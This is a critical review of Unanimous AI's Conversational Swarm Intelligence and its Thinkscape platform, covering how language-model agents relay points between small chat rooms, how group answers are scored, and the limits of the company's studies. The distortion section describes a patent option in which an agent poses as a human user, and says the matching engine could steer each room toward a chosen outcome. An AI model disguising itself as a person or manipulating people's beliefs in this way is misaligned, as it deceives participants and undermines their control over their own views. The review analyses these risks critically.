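# Conversational Swarm Intelligence and Unanimous AI's Thinkscape platform

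## Why large groups struggle to hold one conversation, and how Unanimous AI came to the problem

Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) lets a large group of people hold a single live discussion online. Software splits the group into chat rooms of about five people. In each room, a program called a surrogate agent, which runs on a language model, joins the discussion and shares points that people in other rooms have made. An argument typed in one room can therefore reach the whole group, even though each person talks with only a few others. The US company Unanimous AI introduced the method in 2023 and sells it as a web platform called Thinkscape. The company now also calls the technology Hyperchat AI.

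Louis Rosenberg, who founded and runs Unanimous AI, describes live deliberation "among human groups of unlimited size" in his chapter *Collective Superintelligence* (2025). He also claims that groups that talk this way become much smarter than their typical member, and may one day outdo every person and every AI system taking part. *Thinkscape® for Team Collaboration*, the company's sales copy, offers meetings for "teams of any size", but a few lines later specifies up to 250 people.

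Conversational Swarm Intelligence rests on the premise that ordinary conversation breaks down as more people join. The premise is old and mostly right, but the research behind it is less exact than Unanimous AI's papers make it seem.

### What happens to talk as a group grows

Large groups struggle to hold one conversation partly because each person has less time to speak. In spoken conversation one person talks at a time, so a group of *n* people with *T* seconds has, on average, *T/n* seconds each. Six minutes gives five people 72 seconds each, 50 people about 7 seconds, which is one sentence, and 250 people less than a second and a half. People also don't share the time evenly. *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000) cites earlier studies which found that in discussions among ten or more people, the top four or five contributors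 produce most of the speech.

Typing removes that limit, since fifty people can type at once, but it leaves each of them with too much to read. If everyone sends one 15-word message a minute, each person in a room of five has 60 words a minute to read from the others. In a room of fifty, each person has 735, roughly three times a normal reading pace, leaving no time to reply. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues expect a chat room of 100 people to produce "a stream of singular comments with little interaction among them".

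Fay and colleagues studied who changes whose mind in a group discussion. They divided 150 undergraduates into ten groups of five and ten groups of ten, sat each group around a table, and asked it to act as a university committee handling a case of student plagiarism. Beforehand, each student ranked 13 issues by their importance to the case. After about 20 minutes, each ranked the same issues again, this time by their importance in what the group had said and agreed. The researchers then measured how closely each member's second ranking matched the others', correcting for how much they had agreed at the start.

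In the groups of five, members' rankings ended up closest to those of the people with whom they had traded the most turns, and the member who talked most had no special influence. In the groups of ten, trading turns with someone made no difference, and members' rankings lined up with those of the dominant speaker. The transcripts fit this pattern, with more back-and-forth in the small groups. Sequences in which A speaks, then B, then A again made up 42% of all three-turn runs in the small groups and 29% in the large ones, compared with 17% and 12% expected by chance. Turns were also shorter in the small groups (16.8 words against 22.0), and other members interrupted more of them (31% against 25%).

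Fay and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. One hundred new participants listened to recordings of the discussions. Those who heard a ten-person group agreed more with one another about what had mattered, and agreed more with the group's dominant speaker. The dominant speaker in a five-person group had no such effect on listeners. Fay and colleagues concluded that people in a large group address the whole group, while people in a small one talk to whoever they are answering. The paper's title refers to this difference between dialogue in groups of five and a series of monologues in groups of ten.

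This is good evidence for small groups, but it has two limits. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the paper when they put the ideal size for deliberation at 4 to 7 people, but the experiment compared only groups of five and ten, so it can't show where between those sizes the change comes. The paper's ideal of "about 5", and its idea that things change near ten, come from a 1981 review by A. P. Hare. The students were also speaking face to face, while most of what Unanimous AI has published concerns typed chat, where people don't have to wait their turn.

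The company's other classic reference is a 1970 study by J. Richard Hackman and Neil Vidmar, which Rosenberg and colleagues cite for the finding that participants are most satisfied in groups of around five. Summing up the work a year later in *Effects of Task Characteristics on Performance*, Hackman reported that satisfaction was highest at between four and five people, but that both smaller and larger groups performed better, apparently for different reasons. He also reported substantial differences between participants at the two universities involved, Illinois and Yale, which led to a separate paper on how far small-group findings carry over from one laboratory to another. The study therefore supports the idea that people like groups of five, but not that those groups do the best work. Performance matters more here than satisfaction because the company sells its product on the quality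 of its decisions.

Unanimous AI calls this difficulty the "many minds problem", after the title of a 2020 article that Abi-Esber wrote with Gus Cooney, Adam Mastroianni and Alison Wood Brooks. The article compares what people disclose in pairs and in groups. In *ChatMuse* (2026), Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, who work on conversation aids and have no part in CSI, write that a larger group leaves each person less airtime than a pair does, makes it harder to take turns, and weakens the small signals that show listeners are following. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann list much the same problems in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023), but say they start "beyond a handful of people". Compared with a pair, the problems start with the third person, and a group of five already has them mildly.

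### Polls, votes and what they leave out

Organisations that want the view of several hundred people mostly use statistical aggregation instead of conversation. Each person answers alone, and the organisation takes the average or the most popular choice. Rosenberg's chapter retells the standard example, in which Francis Galton collected some 800 guesses at the weight of an ox in 1906 and found the median surprisingly accurate.

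Averaging many people's guesses works because independent errors cancel. If *n* people guess independently, without any shared bias, and each is typically off by σ, their average is typically off by only σ/√*n*, so a hundred guesses cut the error to a tenth. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average never falls below σ√ρ, however many people answer, because shared errors don't cancel. Discussion can therefore improve the average by bringing out a fact that only one person knew, or worsen it by making everyone wrong in the same direction.

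Two of Rosenberg's complaints about aggregation explain most of the design of CSI. The first is that a tally leaves out people's reasons. It can show that 60% of staff oppose a plan, but not that most of those opponents are worried about the same supplier. The second is that a multiple-choice poll can't produce an option its author didn't think of. Both complaints are fair, but neither is decisive, because a survey can include a free-text box and a language model can sort thousands of answers. A single round of survey answers, though, gives people no chance to hear objections to their reasoning while they can still change their minds.

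Letting people see each other's answers as they come in causes a different problem, social influence bias, in which early opinions shape later ones regardless of quality. Rosenberg's main evidence is an experiment by Lev Muchnik and co-authors, published in *Science* in 2013, on the effect of a random first upvote in online forums. Because the upvote was assigned at random, it was unrelated to quality, so any later advantage must have come from the vote itself. According to Rosenberg, the upvote raised the likelihood of further positive ratings by 32% and shifted final ratings by 25%.

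In that experiment, people voted one after another. Rosenberg extends the point to team messaging on services such as Slack and Discord, but says this is an inference that nobody has studied. The pilot paper predicts that bias should shrink under CSI, because each person sees only a few others at a time and an idea has to win some support in its own room before it travels. "Loudmouths", as the 2023 papers call them, would sway only one room. Fay's experiment suggests that even one room might resist, since the biggest talker in a group of five had no extra influence. But the students in those groups still influenced the people they talked to quite strongly, so small rooms change who does the influencing without making people independent.

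### From a puck to a chat room

Unanimous AI spent most of a decade on the same problem before it tried conversation. Its first system, known as Swarm AI within the company and Artificial Swarm Intelligence in its papers, dates from 2014. In *Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I*, Rosenberg (2016) presented the system to AI researchers through an online platform called UNU. Participants see a puck on the screen with the possible answers around it. Each uses a graphical magnet to pull the puck towards an answer, changing direction and force as the others do the same. Algorithms infer how strongly each person feels from how their magnet moves, and steer the puck until it settles on one answer. Unanimous AI based the system on honeybee swarms, in which scouts "dance" for rival nest sites until one site gathers enough support.

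Rosenberg reports good results for Swarm AI, including a 33% cut in diagnostic errors when small groups of doctors read chest X-rays together. These results are not evidence for CSI, because nobody speaks in a Swarm AI session. Participants pull a puck toward answers that someone must write before the session begins, so the system can forecast, rank or rate, but it cannot come up with a plan. Like a poll, it also leaves no record of why people pulled the way they did.

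In 2021 Willcox, Rosenberg and two colleagues published a design called "hyperswarms", modelled on schools of fish rather than the bees that had inspired the company's earlier work. A fish in a school responds only to a few neighbours, whose movements it senses through an organ along its flank called the lateral line. Because these small groups of neighbours overlap, a turn that begins at one edge of the school soon reaches the other without a leader. Hyperswarms applied that principle to people in networked groups, and according to the pilot paper, the design showed that information could spread across overlapping groups.

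Because people can't follow two conversations at once, human groups can't overlap the way circles of fish do unless something carries the content between them. Whatever carries it has to follow a messy, open-ended discussion, pick out the point that matters, and put it to a new set of people in words that fit. Software that counted votes or tracked magnets couldn't do this, but by 2023 language models could, at least passably. The first pilot used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. The pilot paper lists two gains over the older system: people can propose options that nobody had listed, and they can say why they prefer them.

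### The company, its products and its authors

Rosenberg founded Unanimous AI in 2014, and the first papers on human swarms followed in 2015. The first CSI papers appeared in August and September 2023, with conference versions that autumn. The pilot paper already used the term "HyperChat" for its structure of linked rooms, and the trade name "Hyperchat AI" reached the titles of the company's papers in 2025. The company launched Thinkscape as a product in 2024, but Rosenberg describes a study the company ran on the platform in 2023.

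Unanimous AI's June 2026 blog post *We've Been Busy* announced two new US patents (12,652,261 and 12,634,250) on AI-mediated conversation among large networked groups, bringing the company's total to 39. It also described a 40-minute session in which people and AI agents argued as peers over who would win the football World Cup. In the original idea, however, the agents only relayed what people had said.

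As of November 2026, Unanimous AI offers Thinkscape by text, voice or video, for live meetings or for discussions that run over several days. A translation feature lets each person use their own language. Customers can add what the company calls "(Co)agents", AI participants that search the organisation's documents or the internet, or suggest new ideas. The company also licenses the Hyperchat AI engine to other developers and still sells Swarm.

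Nearly all the evidence on how well CSI works comes from the people who sell it. The regular authors are Rosenberg, Gregg Willcox and Hans Schumann, all of Unanimous AI, often joined by Ganesh Mani of Carnegie Mellon University and sometimes by his colleagues or students. The volunteers in the first pilot came from a summer class that Mani helped teach. Unanimous AI's *Publications* lists only conference papers and one book chapter on CSI, while the older Swarm AI work also appeared in journals, including *npj Digital Medicine* and *California Management Review*.

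Unanimous AI has a direct commercial interest in the results. It owns the patents, charges for the platform, and links to the studies from its sales page under the heading "Proof". That doesn't make a result wrong, and the papers give enough detail for readers to check much of the work. But people with that interest chose the tasks, what to compare CSI with, and which sessions to write up, so the choice of comparison deserves at least as much attention as the headline number.

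## How Thinkscape links small chat rooms into one discussion

### One remark, from room to room

Suppose 48 people are discussing the biggest risk from AI, split among small chat rooms that the company calls ThinkTanks. Someone in ThinkTank 3 types that job losses worry her more than misinformation. Only the handful of other people in her room see the message, which appears immediately, as in any group chat.

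In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2023) describe a prototype in which an "observer agent" sends a chat room's latest messages to a language model every 45 to 65 seconds. The model identifies any new proposal, the reasons people gave for or against earlier ones, and how convinced each speaker seemed. The software stores this in a database and passes a short summary to another room's surrogate agent, which posts it there as a chat message. People in that room can take up the point, dispute it or ignore it, and their messages feed into their own room's next summary.

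At that pace, a room gets five to eight outside messages in a six-minute discussion. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, a later study by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, the agents passed points every 30 to 60 seconds, or 12 to 24 times in a 12-minute session.

Later papers drop the separate observer and give both jobs to the surrogate agent. This is mostly a change of labels, since Unanimous AI's patent *Methods and systems for hyperchat conversations among large networked populations* explains that the agents' names describe functions and that one program can perform them all. It also suggests that a surrogate agent hold its message until the conversation pauses.

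The surrogate agent can report a point as an outsider, as in "I've been observing ThinkTank 3, and they believe", or present it as its own, as in "From my perspective, job loss is a more important factor than misinformation." The patent adds an intermediate version that begins "Having listened to some other users, I would argue". In the 2023 studies, the researchers told participants at the start that the agents were artificial and were passing on points made in other rooms.

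### How a point finds its next room

In the first pilot, Rosenberg and colleagues linked five rooms so that each passed its summary to one neighbour once a minute. The patent describes this kind of network as a ring, in which the last room feeds the first. A ring is simple, but a remark reaches distant rooms only through repeated summaries. With five rooms, the farthest is four summaries away. If, for illustration, each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given point, the point would survive all four about two times in three. The patent lists some ways to address this, including shortcuts across the ring, random links, and a new order of rooms for each round.

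By January 2024, the company had tested group IQ using a fully connected network, in which any room's agent can pass a point directly to any other room (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Collective Superintelligence*). This removes most of the retelling, but software has to choose among the possible routes. With *n* rooms there are *n*(*n* − 1) routes, so even the seven rooms in the IQ study had 42.

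The matching engine chooses which points to pass between rooms, and its rules have changed over time. In the IQ study, agents shared points according to how confident and convinced people in the original room seemed to be. In the brainstorming study, the engine tracked which rooms had a new point to share and which had gone long enough without receiving one from another room. It then picked the point most likely to challenge people in the receiving room, given what they had already discussed.

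*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, a 2026 study of basketball forecasts by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how Thinkscape links rooms. According to the paper, the engine records every point that has come up in each room, whether someone there raised it or an agent brought it in. From the points that are new to a room, it passes on the one that most challenges the room's prevailing opinion. If a room expects the Minnesota Timberwolves to beat the Portland Trail Blazers easily, its agent will probably bring in reasons to doubt it.

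Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperchat and Hypervideo*, say the rule is partly a way to measure people's conviction. Someone who simply goes along with the room reveals little about how sure they are. An objection makes them defend, soften or drop their view, and the software can use that response to estimate their conviction.

The rule also determines how much exposure each view gets. If four of five rooms favour the Timberwolves and one favours the Trail Blazers, an engine that always sends the most challenging point will send arguments for the Trail Blazers into four rooms and arguments for the Timberwolves into one. Four-fifths of what the agents say will then support a view held in only one room. This could easily improve the decision, because majorities often hear too few objections, but it is still a strong editorial choice. The basketball study used the same rule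 throughout, so it can't show whether the rule works better than passing points at random.

### How the software arrives at a group answer

In a Thinkscape discussion, a language model works out each person's view from what they typed. The software then combines these estimates into an answer for the group, without a vote at the end.

The 2023 prototype used GPT-3.5, which reassessed a room after every five messages, or within 15 seconds of a new one. It scored each person's view of each option from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), and anyone who hadn't mentioned an option got a 0 for it. The option with the highest average score across the whole group won.

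This method counts the strength of people's support as well as the number of supporters. Suppose 16 of the 48 people argue that job loss is the biggest risk, each scoring +3, while the other 32 mildly favour misinformation, each scoring +1. If neither side mentions the other's option, job loss averages 1.0 and misinformation 0.67, so job loss wins with half as many supporters. People who type little have little influence, because the options they don't mention count as zeros in the average.

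Later studies changed the formula to suit the question. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked baseball fans who would win a game and by how many runs. The software took a weighted mean of the views it had extracted from the chat, and the researchers classed a predicted margin of 1.5 runs or more as high confidence.

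The basketball study asked which team would beat the bookmaker's points handicap, and how much the group should stake on it. That gave four options: Team A or Team B, with either 10 or 20 points at risk. The model estimated how far each person supported each option, as percentages adding up to 100. The software then averaged those supports across the group and combined them:

*forecast* = −2 × (A, 20 points) − 1 × (A, 10 points) + 1 × (B, 10 points) + 2 × (B, 20 points)

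A result below −0.08 is a pick for Team A, and one above +0.08 is a pick for Team B. Anything in between is a toss-up, and the group makes no forecast.

Suppose the average supports are 0.40 for Team A at 20 points, 0.15 for Team A at 10, 0.15 for Team B at 10 and 0.30 for Team B at 20. With weights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the sum is −0.80 − 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.60 = −0.20. The sum is negative, so the group picks Team A.

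If the model misclassifies some confident supporters of Team A as lukewarm, and moves 0.13 of the support from A at 20 points to A at 10, the forecast becomes −0.54 − 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.60 = −0.07. That is a toss-up, even though nobody has changed sides. In a group of 25, 0.13 of the support is just over three people.

The weights can also overturn a majority. If 60% of the support goes to Team A at 10 points and 40% to Team B at 20, the forecast is +0.20 and the group picks Team B. That is reasonable if the more confident fans know more. But the result then depends on the model's estimate of how sure people are, which is harder to infer from a few typed lines than which team they prefer. In the patent, Unanimous AI concedes that irony, sarcasm, cultural differences and missing context can all cause a model to estimate conviction incorrectly.

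Rosenberg and colleagues report that manual validation of the 2023 scoring found it "highly accurate", but they give no error rate and don't say how many messages they checked. That check also concerned GPT-3.5 and the −3 to +3 scale, so it is weak evidence for the accuracy of the percentages behind the basketball forecasts. A quick vote after each discussion would test the model's interpretation directly. The basketball fans each made a personal prediction before the group talked, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't report a second prediction afterwards.

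The fans also saw a live chart of the software's estimate of support for each option, at first only in their own room, then in one or two others as well, and finally across the whole group. Rosenberg and colleagues say this gradual widening limits social influence bias, because people form a view before they see where everyone else stands. It probably helps a little, but each discussion lasted only five minutes, and a running tally tends to make people follow the crowd. The study had no sessions without the chart for comparison.

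### Additions to the basic design

Contributor agents are the most tested of the company's additions to this design. A contributor agent brings in outside facts, such as a player's statistics, when they seem relevant and nobody in the room has mentioned them. Rosenberg and colleagues chose to keep it separate from the agent that relays other rooms' points, so that people can tell which points came from other participants and which came from AI. Each room has its own contributor agent, so different facts enter different rooms and can then spread between them.

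In 2024, groups picking fantasy baseball teams tried contributor agents called "Infobots". Groups with Infobots scored slightly higher than groups without them, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the study's abstract as reproduced in The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes a test of similar agents in small teams of fans who predicted baseball games together.

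In the video version of Thinkscape, the surrogate agent appears in each call as an animated avatar and speaks its messages. Unanimous AI sells both voice and video versions, but they have much less evidence behind them than text chat. The pilot, the IQ test, the brainstorming study and both sports studies described above all used typed chat. Rosenberg and colleagues chose text for the basketball study to keep paid participants anonymous, and they still list voice and video as subjects for future research.

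The results from text may not carry over to voice. A typed message from an agent takes a few seconds to read, while a spoken one takes up a turn in the conversation. In a room of five people, an agent that talks as much as each of them uses a sixth of the speaking time. The patent also describes timing as harder to manage in voice conversations, and proposes holding messages in a buffer so that the agent doesn't talk over people.

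For people who can't all attend at once, Rosenberg proposes running the discussion in batches. A first group of 100 might talk on Monday and a second on Tuesday, with an extra surrogate agent in each of Tuesday's rooms to put forward Monday's views. Later batches could shrink to one person questioning a "Pluribus Agent", Rosenberg's term for a single agent that represents everyone so far. Influence runs only one way, since Monday's group can't answer Tuesday's objections. To address this, Rosenberg suggests making the first batch large enough that its views don't depend on who happened to speak early. He presents the batch method as a theory and reports no test of it.

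Unanimous AI proposes nesting rooms for very large groups. The fully connected network has worked with hundreds of people, but the number of possible routes grows roughly with the square of the number of rooms. Ten thousand people in rooms of five would need 2,000 rooms, giving the matching engine almost four million routes to consider. The nested design groups rooms into clusters, clusters into larger clusters and so on, with a matching process at each level. With 50 clusters of 40 rooms, the total falls to about 80,000 routes. Nesting would likely require more summarising, because a remark has to pass through its cluster before it can reach people in another one. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this "swarm of swarms" design without reporting a trial.

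### Distortion and steering

Unanimous AI defends the design as safe mainly by claiming that a loud or early speaker can sway only one room and that surrogate agents add no content of their own.

The claim about loud speakers is partly right, since 15 rooms start with 15 different opening remarks, but it assumes that an idea needs support in its own room before it travels. In the pilot's ring, each agent passed on a summary every minute, so a point only had to make it into the summary. Someone who types half of a room's messages supplies half the material for that summary. The newer matching engine doesn't fully solve this, because it can select a point for how sharply it clashes with opinion in other rooms, even if it won little support in its own. Rosenberg and colleagues say that points which sway a room are more likely to travel further, but they don't say how the engine weighs that against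 how sharply a point clashes with opinion elsewhere.

A surrogate agent isn't supposed to introduce facts or opinions that no participant expressed. But it chooses which remarks to pass on, merges several people's remarks into one, and adjusts its wording to convey how strongly the original room felt. Each of these steps can change what the next room understands.

*Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* includes a summary that Thinkscape wrote after 81 Republican voters discussed possible presidential candidates. It opens with "62 participants argued in favor of Ron DeSantis because they believe" and goes on to list more than a dozen reasons, from his donors to his handling of Covid lockdowns. The system had counted 206 supporting reasons, or about three per supporter. Few of the 62, if any, can have argued the whole list, but the summary attributes it to all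 of them. This was a final report for the organisers, but the same merging in a message between rooms would present one person's remark as the view of a whole room.

Errors of this kind can also be less likely than human ones to cancel out across rooms. A domineering participant affects one room directly, and different rooms have different domineering participants, so their effects may partly cancel. But if the same language model writes the summaries in every room, any bias it has, such as favouring fluent arguments over clumsy ones, skews every room in the same direction. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that careless design of AI agents in general can make people's knowledge more uniform, because what the agents contribute depends on the data they can reach and how they distribute their attention.

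Participants may not know whether they are talking to a person or an AI agent. The patent calls the surrogate agent a "simulated (i.e., fake) user" and describes giving it a username that looks like everyone else's. In the version it calls "even more natural", the agent offers opinions as if it were a human member of the room, without mentioning another group. A patent covers things a company might build, so this isn't evidence that Thinkscape works that way today. In the published studies, the researchers told people about the agents, and the voters watched a 90-second animation explaining them. But a notice at the start doesn't tell someone in a fast chat whether "from my perspective" introduces the view of one person or five.

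Both ways of speaking have drawbacks. Rosenberg and colleagues want the surrogate agent to seem like an equal member of the room, with no special authority, so that people judge its points as they would anyone else's. But the more it sounds like an ordinary member, the easier it is to mistake for a person. An agent that reports what ThinkTank 3 believes is more open about its source, but its points carry the weight of a whole room's apparent agreement. Reporting the source seems better, particularly if the agent also says how many people made the point.

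Rosenberg warned of these dangers in *The Manipulation Problem*, an April 2023 workshop paper that called conversational AI a threat to "epistemic agency", meaning people's control over their own beliefs, and urged policymakers to guard against predatory uses. The first CSI papers followed four months later. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) warns that people tend to defer to apparent experts, and that an agent that adapts to its listener poses risks that traditional media did not. Surrogate agents are far less worrying than an advertiser's chatbot, because they pass on other participants' arguments and aren't used to sell anything. But the matching engine tracks what each room believes and chooses the message most likely to affect it. The company uses that ability to improve debate, though someone who wanted a particular outcome could use it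 to send each room the argument most likely to win it over.

A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, instead keeps everyone in one large chat and uses software to group small, related exchanges, which it can summarise and feed back into the main conversation. Those summaries could also distort what people said, but everyone would see the same ones, so no engine would determine which people see which arguments.

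Thinkscape stores what participants say, so a researcher could compare the original messages with the agents' versions and count how often a point changed in meaning or strength, or disappeared. This would be a much better test than any the company has reported so far. The 2023 manual check covered how the model scored people's preferences, but not the summaries that carry their arguments from room to room.

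## Participation and group size: what was tested and what is claimed

Unanimous AI's first experiments with CSI measured how much people typed and how they felt about the experience afterwards. People participated more with CSI than in one large chat room, and most preferred it. But a chat room with dozens of strangers typing at once is a weak baseline, and none of the studies included small rooms without the agents. The largest group in these studies had 241 people, while the company's papers describe conversations among thousands or even millions.

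### Comparisons with one large chat room

In the first pilot, Rosenberg and colleagues put ten questions to about 25 student volunteers, who discussed five in a single chat room and five using CSI, in linked rooms of about five people. Each set had four chess puzzles and one open question about AI ethics, with up to five minutes per question. The researchers counted every suggestion, explanation, agreement, disagreement and question. Students averaged 7.28 of these in the single room and 9.48 using CSI, 30% more.

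They also reported that the variance between students fell by 7.2%, from 94.6 to 87.8, as a sign that people took part more evenly. That figure understates the change, because variance normally rises when everyone types more. As a percentage of the average, the standard deviation fell by about a quarter, from 134% to 99%, though participation was still very uneven.

Eight of the ten questions were chess puzzles with a best move, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many the students got right in either format. This omission is odd, because only the puzzles in the pilot could have shown whether more talk led to better decisions.

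Rosenberg and colleagues next compared CSI with ordinary chat, using two groups of 48 paid participants. Each group spent six minutes discussing which jobs AI automation most threatens and six minutes discussing the biggest risk from AI. One group used chat for the first question and CSI for the second, and the other group did the reverse. Participants each sent 1.02 messages a minute under CSI and 0.70 in chat, an increase of 46%, or about six messages instead of four over six minutes. They also typed 51% more characters under CSI. The people who said least in chat showed the largest increase.

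The company's later papers also repeat a figure from this study, that CSI brings "37% less difference" between the most and least active people. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the number of characters typed by the person at the 90th percentile with the number typed by the person at the 10th. That ratio was 37% higher in chat than under CSI, which means it was 27% lower under CSI, not 37% (a fall from 137 to 100 is 27%). For messages instead of characters, the ratio was only about 12% lower.

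Afterwards, 65% of the people surveyed preferred CSI and 16% preferred chat, while 67% felt more heard in CSI and 8% felt more heard in chat. Only 51% thought the group had justified its answers better in CSI, which is not a statistically significant majority. The researchers surveyed only one of the two groups, the one that used CSI first, so all the respondents had used chat second, on a different question, and may have rated it lower because they were getting bored.

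The brainstorming study did not have that flaw. Rosenberg and colleagues asked two groups of about 75 people to imagine working for a company stuck with a large stock of traffic cones or toilet plungers, and to think of new ways to sell them. Each group spent 12 minutes in Thinkscape and 12 minutes in a single chat room, in opposite orders, and both groups took the survey. Of the 147 people who responded, 75% preferred Thinkscape overall. Support for Thinkscape ranged from 66% to 88% across the seven questions, and all seven results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is solid evidence that people prefer CSI to a chat room of about 75 people.

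It is not evidence of anything else. The researchers adapted the Alternative Use Task, a standard creativity test that psychologists usually score by counting ideas and rating their originality, but they reported no such scores for either format. Participants said CSI was better at bringing out good answers, but under CSI each of them had followed only one of the 15 rooms, plus whatever that room's agent brought in.

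### Voters and gumballs

The session in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* had no comparison group. For six minutes, 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms discussed which of six candidates the American public would support most, and they gave 410 reasons for and against them. The researchers say the group converged on Ron DeSantis, but about 60 people favoured him at the start and 55 at the end. Their significance test shows only that he was more popular in the group than the other five, which a one-question poll would also have found. The session does show that CSI can collect arguments quickly, and a one-question poll wouldn't have collected the 410 reasons.

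The largest of the studies, *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), asked 241 people to estimate how many gumballs were in a jar from a photograph. They answered alone in a survey and also discussed the question for four minutes in 47 Thinkscape rooms of five or six people. In both formats, they chose from ten preset answers. For the discussions, the software estimated from the chat how much support each answer had and took a weighted average.

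The average individual was off by 361 gumballs, or 55%. The average of the survey answers was off by 163 (25%), and the CSI estimate by 82 (12%). These errors imply a jar of about 659 gumballs.

CSI's estimate had half the error of the survey average, but this was a single discussion about one jar. If the two methods were equally good, CSI would be more accurate on about half of all jars. The significance test doesn't show that CSI is better than the survey average, because Rosenberg and colleagues compared CSI only with the average individual, whom the survey average would almost certainly beat as well. In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg writes that "CSI groups had an average estimation error of 12%", which sounds like the result of repeated trials.

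The survey average also counted everyone equally, while the CSI estimate gave more weight to answers that people argued for strongly. Some of the improvement could have come from that weighting rather than from the conversation, and a survey could copy the weighting by asking people how sure they are.

Rosenberg and colleagues also gave the photograph to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which guessed 370 to 390, 42% too low. GPT-4 assumed a jar 15 cm wide and 25 cm tall, which would hold about 4,420 cubic centimetres, but miscalculated the volume as 1,767. With the right volume and a realistic allowance for the gaps between gumballs, the same method gives roughly 650, closer than any of the human results. That would have been partly luck, since the model was guessing the jar's size. A single miscalculated answer from 2023 doesn't show how CSI compares with AI today.

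### What the agents add

In all three comparisons with a chat room, CSI both put people in smaller rooms and added agents. Separating the two effects would take a third condition, in which people talk in unlinked rooms the same size as CSI's. Any advantage of linked rooms over unlinked ones would then be due to the agents. In the pilot paper, Rosenberg and colleagues assert that splitting people up isn't enough, because information can't spread between the rooms, but they didn't test this claim.

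Smaller rooms alone could explain most of the gains in participation, because they leave people less to read. At the rates in the 48-person study, each person had about 250 words a minute to read in the single chat room, but would have just over 30 in a room of five. People would probably type more and feel more heard in the smaller room, with or without an agent.

Small separate groups can also produce very accurate answers. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, with no agents linking the groups. Averaging the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than averaging the individual ones. The average from just four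 groups, or twenty people, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual answers.

The gumball result follows the same pattern, and the gumball rooms may have been nearly unlinked anyway. Suppose each room that has heard an idea passes it to one new room every minute, so that the number of rooms reached doubles. That is about the fastest an idea can spread at one message a minute, and after four minutes it has reached 16 of the 47 rooms. The agents in this study passed points to neighbouring rooms. If each room had a single neighbour, as in the first pilot, an idea would have reached only five rooms before time ran out. Most people therefore can't have heard most of the others' ideas, although Rosenberg and colleagues call the session "a single unified conversation".

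Linking the rooms could even make an estimate worse, because shared errors don't cancel and passing arguments around tends to make the rooms' mistakes more alike. With σ as the typical error of one room's answer and ρ as the correlation between rooms, the average of *n* rooms is typically off by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors of 47 rooms have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of their average is 0.35σ, where σ is the typical error of a single room. If linking the rooms raised the correlation to 0.3, the average's error would be 0.56σ. Each room's own error would then have to fall by almost 40% for the average to be as accurate as it was without the links. These correlations are only illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones for CSI.

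The agents could still be useful, and should help most when people in one room know something the other rooms need, such as a fault in a product that only the repair staff have seen. Guessing the number of gumballs in a photo everyone can see is a poor test of this, although a clever way of counting them could spread between rooms. A better experiment would give different rooms different facts, choose a problem nobody could solve without combining them, and compare linked with unlinked rooms. It would be easy to run on Thinkscape, since the company would only have to switch the agents off for the unlinked rooms.

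### Claims of unlimited scale

When describing CSI, most of the company's papers list group sizes much larger than those they test. For example, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) defines CSI as a technology for groups of 25 to 2,500 people, but tests it on groups of 25 to 30 choosing fantasy football players.

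| Study | Group sizes it is said to allow | People per group tested |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, 2023 | 250, 2,500 or 25,000 | about 25 |
| AI risks, 2023 | 300, 3,000 or 30,000 | 48 |
| Republican voters, 2023 | 400, 4,000 or 40,000 | 81 |
| Gumballs, 2023 | 250, 2,500 or 25,000; possibly millions | 241 |
| Fantasy football, 2024 | 25 to 2,500 | 25 to 30 |
| Brainstorming, 2025 | 50, 500 or 5,000 | about 75 |

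In the gumball paper, Rosenberg and colleagues named 1,000 people as a milestone for future work. The IQ, brainstorming and sports studies that followed all used smaller groups. The full title of *Hyperchat and Hypervideo*, as Unanimous AI lists it, refers to conversations "at Unlimited Scale", but Rosenberg's example in his chapter is a video conference with 36 people.

Thinkscape limits how many people can take part at once, so it is inaccurate to call its group size "unlimited". Rosenberg's chapter puts the capacity at 400 people, and Unanimous AI's *Thinkscape Pricing* lists moderated 45-minute sessions for up to 100, 250 or 400. The company's current sales copy gives a maximum of 250. Its product page *Hyperchat AI* fairly describes conversations among thousands of people as a goal.

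A platform limit might just reflect what customers want to pay for. More importantly, none of these studies ran the same task with groups of different sizes, so we can't tell whether CSI gets better or worse as groups grow. In both the pilot and the 48-person study, the researchers predicted that larger groups would benefit more. The gain in participation was larger with 48 people (46%) than with 25 (30%), but the two studies used different people, tasks and ways of counting. The gain over a single chat room should also grow simply because the chat room gets worse as more people join.

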